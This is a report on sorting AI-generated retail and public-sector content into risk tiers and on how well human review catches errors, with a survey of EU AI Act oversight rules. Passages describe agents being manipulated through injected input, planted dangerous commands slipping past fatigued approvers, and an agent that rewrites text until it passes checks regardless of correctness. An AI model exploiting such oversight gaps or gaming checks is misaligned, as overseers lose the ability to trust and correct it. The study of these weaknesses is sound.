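The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) divides texts into four categories: legal documents, policy and administrative documents, information for the public, and incoming material such as letters from national authorities. A translator working on an EU law must keep the sentence boundaries of the original and copy quotations of legal provisions from an official database. A press release must also be correct, but the translator may split sentences and rewrite the headline to make it catchier.

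The Commission sorts texts by purpose rather than by possible harm, and its instructions are for human translators, but they include a useful warning about internal documents. Letters from national authorities are mostly for internal use but often feed directly into draft laws, so a mistranslation can have effects well beyond the office where it was made.

The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) treats internal drafts as low risk, puts public-facing and sensitive work in a "medium- to high-risk" class, and prohibits some uses. The "medium- to high-risk" class is very broad, covering both the translation of a public notice and support for decisions about who is eligible for a service. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) lists advertisements and social media posts under "mid-risk" uses, but describes them as high-risk in the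 accompanying text because the public will see them.

Vendors and consultants don't agree about social media posts either. EverWorker's *Prompt Governance for Brand-Safe, Scalable Marketing Content* puts them in the middle of three tiers, which requires brand review and fact-checking, and reserves the top tier for paid advertisements, landing pages, customer stories and content for regulated industries. *AI Content Governance*, a guide on an individual's website, calls social posts low risk and has an editor check only 10% to 20% of them. EverWorker sells AI software and gives no error data to support its tiers, so its scheme is little more than evidence of what vendors propose.

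Much of this disagreement comes from sorting content by channel. A new year greeting to customers and a claim that an air fryer prevents heart disease can both be social media posts. A company will get more useful tiers if it sorts posts by what they claim.

### Factors that matter for content

The kind of claim a text makes determines how it can be checked and what the company may owe if it is wrong. An opinion, such as calling a kettle's colour cheerful, leaves little to check. A factual claim, such as a capacity of 1.7 litres, can be wrong, but software can compare it with the data sheet. A price or a contract term may bind the company. A health or financial claim can hurt someone who relies on it, and a copywriter rarely has the evidence to judge it. A course for grant writers from the vendor Grantable similarly distinguishes an inaccurate statistic, which is embarrassing, from a wrong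 budget commitment, which is contractually binding.

Regulated subjects have specific rules that apply even when the wording sounds harmless. An offer to pay for a cooker in monthly instalments may count as an advertisement for credit, and the law may require the company to state the total cost. An editor who knows only about cookers could approve the offer without noticing that the total cost is missing.

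People are identifiable if readers could recognise them, even if they are unnamed. The City of San José lets staff generate a picture of a giraffe in a suit and tie, but expects them to find a real photograph if they want a picture of the mayor at City Hall. The City and County of San Francisco bans generated images, audio and video that viewers could mistake for real people.

Who appears to be speaking also matters. Readers take a product description as the shop's own words, a testimonial as a customer's and an apology as the management's. EverWorker warns that a request to "write a customer quote" can produce a testimonial from somebody who doesn't exist. An approver can't make that acceptable, because the endorsement would still be invented. Such content belongs on a list of prohibited uses, which the software vendor SmartSuite calls tier 0.

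Audience means who will read the text and what they may do because of it. A mistake in instructions for sterilising a baby's bottle can do more harm when ten parents read it than a mistake in a kettle listing seen by a thousand shoppers. Reach is the number of people who see a mistake before someone corrects it. MarTech's *Risks of AI-generated creative* points out that reach grows when a system connected to a product feed repeats one claim in advertisements, emails and chatbot replies.

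Recall means how reversible a text is once it goes out. Staff can correct a web page in minutes, but an email stays in the customer's inbox. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, along with making payments and permanently deleting data. If a company applied that advice to every message, someone would have to approve each notice that a parcel has left the warehouse. Poor recall should therefore raise a message's tier only when its content could also do harm.

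Timing covers both when a text is published and how long it stays true. For example, an offer that was correct on Sunday is wrong on Monday if the sale has ended.

### Internal and external audiences

One company in IMDA's framework varies its controls by audience. Stability Solutions, which builds data verification systems, runs 26 AI agents for its own staff. The agents write code, fix network problems and send a morning briefing, and the company gives them as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. If the engineers plan an upgrade, for example, the agents tell them which marketing activities it could disrupt.

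The company judged the risk to be higher for Howard, its first agent for outsiders, because a stranger could manipulate it. Howard answers questions about the company and its AI system. It has its own memory, filled from a dataset that the internal agents select, and explicit rules against disclosing trade secrets or personal data. Employees also read each outsider's message before Howard receives it, to remove attacks and intrusive questions. The company expects to drop this step as Howard becomes safer and more reliable.

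The employees check the data that goes into Howard but not its replies. That is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it won't stop Howard from giving a wrong answer to an innocent question. A shop's customers mostly ask innocent questions, so the appliance company would have to check the replies as well. External safety also depends partly on the internal agents. If one of them adds an unannounced product to Howard's dataset, Howard could reveal it to customers. Stability Solutions supplied this account itself, and IMDA reports no error rates for either kind of agent.

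### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

The following scheme is an illustration for the appliance company, and its time limits are invented.

| Tier | Entry conditions | Approver | Checks | Records | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release with sampled review | Courtesy or opinion, without facts, prices or promises; easy to delete | Nobody for single items | An employee reads a weekly sample | Text, time and model version | Immediate release; correction within a working day |
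| 2. Release after automatic checks | Software can compare every fact with an approved source | Nobody for single items; the owner of the data approves the rules | Software compares facts and blocks listed words; an employee reads a weekly sample | As tier 1, plus data version and test results | Release within seconds; correction within an hour |
| 3. Approval by an editor | Promises, prices or terms that need judgement | A trained editor | The editor compares the whole item with its sources | Exact version, editor's name and changes | Decision within four working hours |
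| 4. Specialist approval or human writing | Health, safety, legal or financial claims; injuries; real people's likenesses; accusations; named competitors; statements for the whole company | The relevant specialist, plus a senior manager in a crisis | The specialist examines the evidence for each claim | As tier 3, plus the evidence and an expiry date | Two working days; 30 minutes in an emergency |

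An item belongs in the highest tier for which it meets any condition. Being public is not a condition, so this rule doesn't put everything in tier 4. Anything the software can't classify goes to an editor. Corrections are due sooner in tier 2 than in tier 1 because one wrong entry in the product database may appear in thousands of places.

Automatic checks need a current source. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, built a system that fills in security questionnaires. Early versions gave inaccurate answers when the document collection contained expired files, so the developers recorded version numbers and expiry dates and let the agent use only current documents. The agent's answers must also pass automatic assessments, and the system stops the agent if it hasn't passed within three attempts. The appliance company needs a similar limit, and an editor should see the text after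 three failures, because an agent that can rewrite a text without limit will eventually produce one that passes the checks, whether or not it is right.

Tier 4 allows for human writing because a specialist can't repair every AI draft. MarTech suggests asking whether AI is appropriate at all for a message that needs empathy, such as a memorial. Vanderbilt University received heavy criticism for using ChatGPT to draft an email about a school shooting, and more careful proofreading would probably not have prevented that criticism. The City of San José mentions the case in its guidance on messages to staff and trusted partners, which it classes as low risk. The illustrative scheme puts any message about a death or an injury in tier 4, whoever receives it, and a person writes the condolences.

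When several specialists need to review a text, they can save time by reading it at the same time, as the vendor Aproove recommends. But a lawyer and an engineer may then change the same sentence in incompatible ways. Somebody has to merge their changes, and both have to approve the result.

### Ten items from one retailer

Suppose the appliance company's shares trade on a stock exchange and its AI system works on the items below. All volumes are invented.

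| Item | Example | Deciding factor | Tier | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review reply | Thanks a customer for a five-star review | No facts or promises | 1 | 1,500 a month |
| Product description | States a kettle's size and wattage | Facts that match the data sheet | 2 | 1,000 a month |
| Translation | Puts kettle descriptions into French and Polish | Same facts as the original | 2 | 2,000 a month |
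| Refund answer | Confirms that a customer will get €85 back | Promise of money | 3 | 400 a month |
| Price promotion | Emails 80,000 customers about 20% off toasters | Terms that nobody can recall | 3 | 20 a month |
| Comparative claim | Calls a blender quieter than a named rival | Named competitor | 4 | 5 a month |
| Health claim | Credits an air fryer with lowering cholesterol | Claim about health | 4 | 3 a month |
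| Customer likeness | Moves a customer's photograph into a different kitchen | Real person in an advertisement | 4 | 10 a month |
| Crisis statement | Responds to a child's burn | Injury; speaks for the company | 4, human writing | 2 a year |
| Results announcement | Reports the quarterly profit | Financial claim to investors | 4 | 4 a year |

Half of the item types are in tier 4, but they make up only about 0.4% of the items. The comparative claim, the translation and the review reply are the hardest to place.

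An engineer and a lawyer should approve a comparative claim, such as "quieter than the rival's blender", before its first use. An editor can confirm that a test report shows a four-decibel difference but probably can't judge whether the test ran both blenders at the same speed. The rival also has a reason to challenge the claim and may launch a quieter model next month. If the engineer and lawyer approve an exact sentence about two named models and set an expiry date, later uses of that sentence need only an automatic check. Changing "quieter" to "quietest" would require new approval, because the test covered only one rival. BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (2026) proposes a similar approach for whole AI projects, routing them by risk, novelty and whether safeguards already exist.

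San José's July 2023 rules banned AI translation, according to Cities Today. By 2025 the city had built a translation assistant from existing texts paired with their translations, and had reclassified translation as mid-risk. A fluent speaker should check the result whenever possible, and staff must label any translation that no person has verified.

A translation needs at least the tier of its original, so safety instructions stay in tier 4 in every language. It may need a higher tier because software can confirm that the French description still says 1.7 litres, but may miss that a warning never to immerse the kettle has lost its "never". The City of San José mentions translating the text back into the original language as a weaker substitute for a fluent reader. That might reveal the missing word, but a model could also make a second mistake that hides the first. Tier 2 is therefore suitable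 only for languages in which somebody can read the weekly sample. If nobody at the company reads Polish, an outside translator should approve the Polish texts. A person should also review translated slogans, because wordplay is usually lost even when the translation is correct.

**Review reply.** The tier depends on what the customer wrote, and the star rating is a poor guide to that. A customer may give five stars and write, "Wonderful service after the lid burst and burned my hand." An automatic thank-you would insult her in public, and the company would overlook a report of a dangerous product. The software should apply the entry conditions to the review as well as the reply, and send any mention of an injury, a fire or a lawyer to a person. A word list will miss the customer who writes that the cooker "took my eyebrows off". Staff who read the weekly sample need to see each review with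 its reply, because they can't tell from the reply alone whether it was appropriate.

### Items that combine tiers

In many texts, only a few words could cost the company money. The company can lock those words and let the AI system write the rest. In a toaster promotion, for example, the old price, the new price, the end date and the conditions come from a database that the system can't change. The system writes the headline and the surrounding sentences. Before release, software checks that the locked parts are intact and that the AI-written text contains no other prices, dates or percentages.

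The European Commission's rules for translators contain the same idea. Translators take exact quotations of legal provisions from a database, but they can choose the other wording in a press release. For the toaster promotion, an editor could approve the template and one finished email. If the system then writes 300 versions for different toaster models, those versions need only the automatic checks.

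The words around a locked figure can still be wrong. If the locked discount is 20% and the system adds "toasters at half price", the advertisement is false even though every locked figure is correct. The software has to look for words such as "half", "free" and "guaranteed" as well as digits. Even then, a picture of a more expensive toaster could make the correct price misleading.

In a reply about a refund, the wording the AI system writes itself may be riskier than the amount. The order system supplies the €85, and an employee has approved it. The AI system adds an apology: "We are sorry that our faulty toaster damaged your kitchen." The customer had only said that the toaster didn't fit on her worktop, so the company would be admitting a defect and damage that nobody reported. The company could lock the apology too, or have the editor read that sentence with particular care.

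A mixed item should take the tier of its riskiest unlocked part. Parts that a specialist has approved don't raise the tier while they remain unchanged and in date, but the automatic checks must cover the whole item, including its pictures.

### When an event changes the tier overnight

At nine on a Tuesday evening, the appliance company learns that a pressure cooker has burned a child. It has forty posts scheduled for Wednesday, and one of them reads "Turn up the pressure this weekend!" An editor approved it a week ago. If it goes out unchanged at eight the next morning, readers will take it for indifference or a joke about the accident.

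An ordinary review of the AI system may take days, and the company has eleven hours. A quicker procedure for scheduled content could work like this:

1. The press officer on duty sets an alert for the product and the subject, in this case pressure cookers and burns.
2. The scheduling software moves matching items to tier 4 and holds them. It also holds items without labels, because it can't tell what they concern.
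3. The same alert applies to advertisements, newsletters, chatbot answers and review replies.
4. A specialist releases, changes or deletes each held item. The alert ends after 48 hours unless somebody renews it.

The software has to check the tier again at the moment of release, because circumstances can change after approval. A search for "pressure" will miss a video of a smiling child beside a stove, but the press officer can look through all forty posts in ten minutes, at 15 seconds each. Holding them all for a day would do the company very little harm. The approved safety warning must be exempt, or the alert will block the one message that customers need.

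Anyone on duty should be able to set such an alert, but only someone more senior should be able to end it early. The company also needs alerts for events it didn't cause. For example, after a rival recalls a dangerous blender, a cheerful post about blender safety may look like gloating.

The tier can also fall over time. Before the results announcement, even an internal draft that contains the profit figure is sensitive, because someone could trade on it. Once the announcement is public, a post that repeats the figure exactly needs only an automatic check. Calling the figure a "record profit" would add a new financial claim and return the post to tier 4.

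### Too many tiers, or too much in the top one

Extra tiers may make risk ratings more precise, but each one adds a boundary that staff can disagree about. SmartSuite suggests that each tier should lead to a different workflow, which is a good test of whether a company needs the tier. If "medium" and "medium-high" items go to the same editor for the same checks, the company needs only one tier for both.

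A separate tier can still be worthwhile if its reviewers catch more mistakes. Suppose the appliance company splits tier 3 and sends some items to a senior editor who costs €6 more per item and catches 70% of mistakes instead of 60%. If 2% of items contain a mistake, she catches one more mistake per 500 items, at an extra cost of €3,000. The split is worthwhile only for items where a mistake would cost more than that, which excludes an €85 refund but may include a promotion sent to 80,000 people.

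Labelling everything high risk would leave specialists with little time for the items that need them. The table contains 4,938 items in a normal month, excluding crisis statements and results announcements. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take specialists 823 hours, the work of more than five full-time employees. Reviewing only the 18 items that belong in tier 4 would take three hours. If the company had one lawyer with 40 hours a month and sent her everything, she could spend 29 seconds on each item, including the health claims.

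A high-risk label may also make no difference to how staff handle a text. The City of San José calls social media posts high-risk, but in its example staff review the output, edit it to suit the city and post it. The city offers no guidance for such posts beyond its general principles and rules. San Francisco does set demanding conditions for its broad middle tier, including deep expertise in the subject. Those conditions are reasonable for a text about eligibility for a service but excessive for a reminder that a park closes at six. Both cities wrote their rules for employees who use AI to draft texts, and broad tiers are easier to remember. A shop that releases thousands of items a month has more to gain from narrower tiers.

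BCG recommends a self-service tier for common, low-risk uses. Teams can proceed without waiting for approval as long as they follow standard practices, and the company keeps the project on its list of AI uses. This tier gives employees a reason to use the official system. If a shop manager has to wait two days for permission to post a birthday greeting, she may write it with a chatbot on her own phone, outside that system.

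EY's *When everyone creates with AI, what’s left for the CMO to govern?* warns that staff outside marketing already produce a growing amount of AI content without review. The article is a consultant's opinion, but it cites a figure that 63% of organisations let employees outside the software department build their own AI tools. The appliance company could limit the problem by giving each branch an approved tool for tier 1 texts and letting only a few trained people have the passwords to its public accounts. A sales assistant could still promise a refund from her own email address, so the company also has to tell staff outside marketing which promises need approval.

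## Does human review give the protection that the tiers assume?

Putting a text in a higher tier lowers its risk only if the person who reviews it catches mistakes. The earlier examples used an invented catch rate of 60%, which cut the average loss on a refund reply from €10 to €4 and brought it under the appliance company's limit of €5. If the reviewer catches fewer than half of the mistakes, the average loss stays above the limit, and the company pays €4 for a review that doesn't make the reply safe enough to send.

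### A measured catch rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Claude Code is a coding agent whose manual mode asks the user for permission before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

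If reviewers caught 13.6% of mistakes, a refund reply would still lose the company €8.64 on average after approval. Review would pay for itself only where a mistake costs more than about €1,470, compared with €333 at the assumed catch rate.

Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. An editor who knows the refund rules may review a short reply far better than a tester reviews a line of code. But the planted commands were meant to be obvious, whereas a wrong return date looks just like a correct one.

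People seem to struggle to notice errors that don't stand out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large effects. When a new display spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

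*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from an experiment where 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An editor does the same if she checks a kettle description for grammar but never opens the data sheet. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well they review.

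### Why attention and skill decline

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about control rooms in the process industries, where computers had taken over the routine work. She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

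Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they noticed fewer of them after about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for much longer than that when very little happens on it.

Skills also fade without practice, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run the process by hand. The appliance company could face the same problem. Its present editors can spot an implausible wattage because they used to write the descriptions, but someone hired only to approve them might miss one.

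Bainbridge's most serious objection is that people have "an impossible task" when they check a system that decides better than they do. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person who checks its decisions has no sound basis for rejecting one.

An editor has some advantages over a control-room operator, since she has each text in front of her and can look up the facts. But she is also looking for something rare. In an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than 1% did. At those rates, an editor checking 1,000 texts would miss 16 mistakes if there were 100, and about three if there were nine. A better AI system would therefore still let fewer mistakes through, but the editor would catch a smaller share of the mistakes it made.

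### Automation bias

Even an alert reviewer may accept a machine's output when the evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. People save effort by following a suggestion, and they tend to assume that the machine knows more than they do. They may also try less hard when they share a task with a machine, as they would with a colleague. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce its power.

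Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves a reply that gives customers 60 days to return a toaster when the rules on her desk allow 30. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't check a reply because the fact-checking software flagged nothing. If a company adds automatic checks before an editor's approval, the editor may rely on them and read less carefully.

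*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed research on how people use advice from algorithms. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias also persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output, although some training for pilots has reduced particular errors.

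People also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. They were frequently harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people overrule a system can therefore introduce new errors.

### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

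Green mainly criticizes the rules that rely on human reviewers. He examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can provide that oversight. Oversight then gives false reassurance. Because a person has the final word, an agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, and the public objects less.

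The rules also shift blame to the employee who approved a decision that turns out to be wrong, even though managers chose the algorithm, the workload and the deadline. If the appliance company sends one employee 400 refund replies a month and she misses a false promise, the approval record includes her name but not that of the manager who gave her 30 seconds for each reply.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. If the algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He doesn't recommend removing people and letting algorithms decide. Before relying on its reviewers, a company could apply the evidence requirement by measuring how many errors they catch.

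Green's evidence is less conclusive for ordinary business content. Many of the studies concern predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which can't be checked when the decision is made, whereas an editor can look up a fact such as a kettle's capacity. Green also cites an exception, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania that found staff had overridden many of its errors.

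### When a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

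| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People using the system reached 69%, four percentage points below the system alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when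 to trust the AI.

These results support the earlier advice to have reviewers check what they know better than the system does. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average.

Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and about 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options. Human-AI combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content, with an average effect of +0.19, but this comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Approving a finished text is also closer to the decision tasks that showed losses than to writing a text together.

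### Approval habits in practice

Users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

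Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more errors. Users have more occasions to interrupt an agent that never stops to ask, and they supplied missing context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using the agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

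Too many approval requests can lead users to stop reviewing actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. The reports can't show how often approval prevented damage, because people rarely report accidents that didn't happen.

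Review capacity can also run short across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

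| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and dealt with the extra work by approving more without comment. Those approvals may have been careful, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to criticise. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal.

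Human reviewers at this firm were as likely to review AI-written code as other code by the same developer in the same month, and they left about 9% more comments on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Volume therefore seems a more likely reason for thin review than indifference to AI output. None of these studies isolates the effect of time pressure, since someone who has answered 50 requests may be hurried, tired or used to harmless ones.

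### Fewer requests, and better ones

Several AI companies want people to approve fewer actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. On that view, a system that refers 500 actions a day to one person can be less safe than one that refers five.

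Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about larger decisions. The difference doesn't show that they catch more errors, because a user may reject a sound plan in favor of one she prefers. Anthropic's experiment also suggests that making fewer requests is not enough, since the testers let through more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session.

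The content of the request probably matters too. IMDA recommends keeping it short while making the risk clear. For an €85 refund, the approver needs the purchase date, the returns rule and the amount next to the sentence that promises the money, so she doesn't have to search a long chat for them.

A company can also choose a system that needs less checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

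When the queue still grows too long, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The company has to set the queue limit beforehand, or the reviewers will probably clear the backlog by reading faster.

### Planted errors

Both *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment shows that this works as a measurement, but not that reviewers improve when they know errors are being planted.

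The company needs many planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. Even if it plants 50 and reviewers catch 30, the true rate probably lies between about 46% and 72%. Adding all 50 to one month's 400 refund replies would make about one reply in eight wrong, instead of one in fifty. Reviewers would then find errors more easily, as in the baggage experiment, and the measured catch rate would be too high. Planting five a month avoids most of this bias but takes ten months.

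Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the computer. The company can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors and showing them afterwards which ones it planted. It also has to make sure that a planted error never reaches a customer, even if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing.

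### Written reasons, expertise and second checks

IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. Psychologists have found less automation bias among people who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, which supports the idea indirectly. But Bainbridge noted that operators who keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise type "checked" for every case without reading it. Requiring the purchase date and the rule that applies would make it harder to approve a refund without reading the request.

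IMDA recommends reviewers with expertise in the subject, as do Mitchell and colleagues. The meta-analysis supports this advice, since people improved results where they were better than the AI. However, experts are also prone to automation bias. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested a similar measure in 1983, a short period of manual control in every shift. The editor could write every twentieth refund reply herself, though neither source tests how much practice is enough.

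A second check helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but they may well miss the same errors. In cockpit research, a second crew member did not reduce automation bias.

The second check can also be automatic. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous) blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, which a company would need to know before replacing its reviewers.

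Automatic reviewers also create work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed software developers, and 89% of those surveyed checked whether the AI tool's comments were valid. The paper's results don't support the claim that AI review solves the problem of volume.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change the system's proposals. It warns that a low rate may mean reviewers approve without looking. A low rate may also mean that the system rarely makes mistakes. The table shows three invented cases, each with 10,000 refund replies.

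| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts rejected | Override rate | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | None | 0.2% | 180 |
| 0.33% | 60% | None | 0.2% | 13 |
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 3.1% | 180 |

A careless reviewer checking a mediocre system produces the same override rate as a careful reviewer checking a good one. In the last row, the override rate looks better, but just as many wrong replies reach customers, and the reviewer has rejected almost 300 correct ones. A manager who sets a target for overrides may get this result.

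Response times have a similar weakness. A reviewer who approves a 100-word reply in three seconds can't have read it properly, but one who takes five minutes may have been doing something else. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', but that won't reveal a problem if the whole team has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These are all recommendations, and neither source reports how reliably they identify poor review.

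To interpret the override rate, the company needs a separate measure of either the system's errors or the reviewer's catch rate. It can measure the catch rate by planting errors. For real drafts, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends having people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their answers with what reviewers caught under normal workload. Suppose an experienced employee rechecks a month's 400 refund drafts, including the rejected ones, and finds eight mistakes, two of which the reviewer had stopped. That is a catch rate of 25%, but eight cases are too few for a reliable percentage, so the company should repeat the exercise for several months. If the rate holds, the average loss per reply is still €7.50 after approval, and the company has to lower the cap on refunds, add an automatic check or give the reviewer fewer replies.

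## What do AI laws and official frameworks require?

Law can make human review worth paying for even when the reviewer catches few mistakes. In the European Union, a company may publish a text without an AI label if it has the text properly reviewed, and a company that lets software refuse someone credit without human involvement may break data protection law. Both rules are binding. Singapore's government and the American standards institute NIST have published broader, voluntary advice on human oversight.

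### Risk classes in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, and to some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. The Act has four risk classes, based mainly on what a system is for.

| Class | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Manipulates people in ways that seriously harm them | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | Ranks job applicants | Testing, records and human oversight |
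| Transparency risk | Answers customers as a chatbot | People must learn that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Filters spam | No duties specific to the class |

A system can have duties from two classes at once, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants does.

Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the list includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' reputations, so marketing copy is seldom high risk, however much it matters to the company. The appliance company's accident statement belongs in the company's own top tier, but the system that writes it is not high risk under the Act.

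Some systems close to marketing are exceptions. The list includes systems that target job advertisements at particular people and systems meant to influence how people vote.

AI inside a product can also be high risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to narrow this category to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that keeps a pressure cooker's lid locked until the pressure falls could qualify, but a recipe assistant in the same cooker would not, because it only helps the user.

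A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. Its provider, the company that develops it or puts its name on it, must document that assessment and register the system. A tool that converts CVs into a common format may qualify for this exemption, but a tool that profiles applicants to rank them remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

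### Oversight in proportion to risk

Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to matching automation to risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

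A provider can satisfy Article 14 by strengthening oversight without reducing the system's autonomy. The article sets a fixed minimum of human involvement for only one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest safeguard, because Green found that the bias persisted among people told to verify the output.

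None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people about chatbots, deepfakes and certain AI texts | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
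| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

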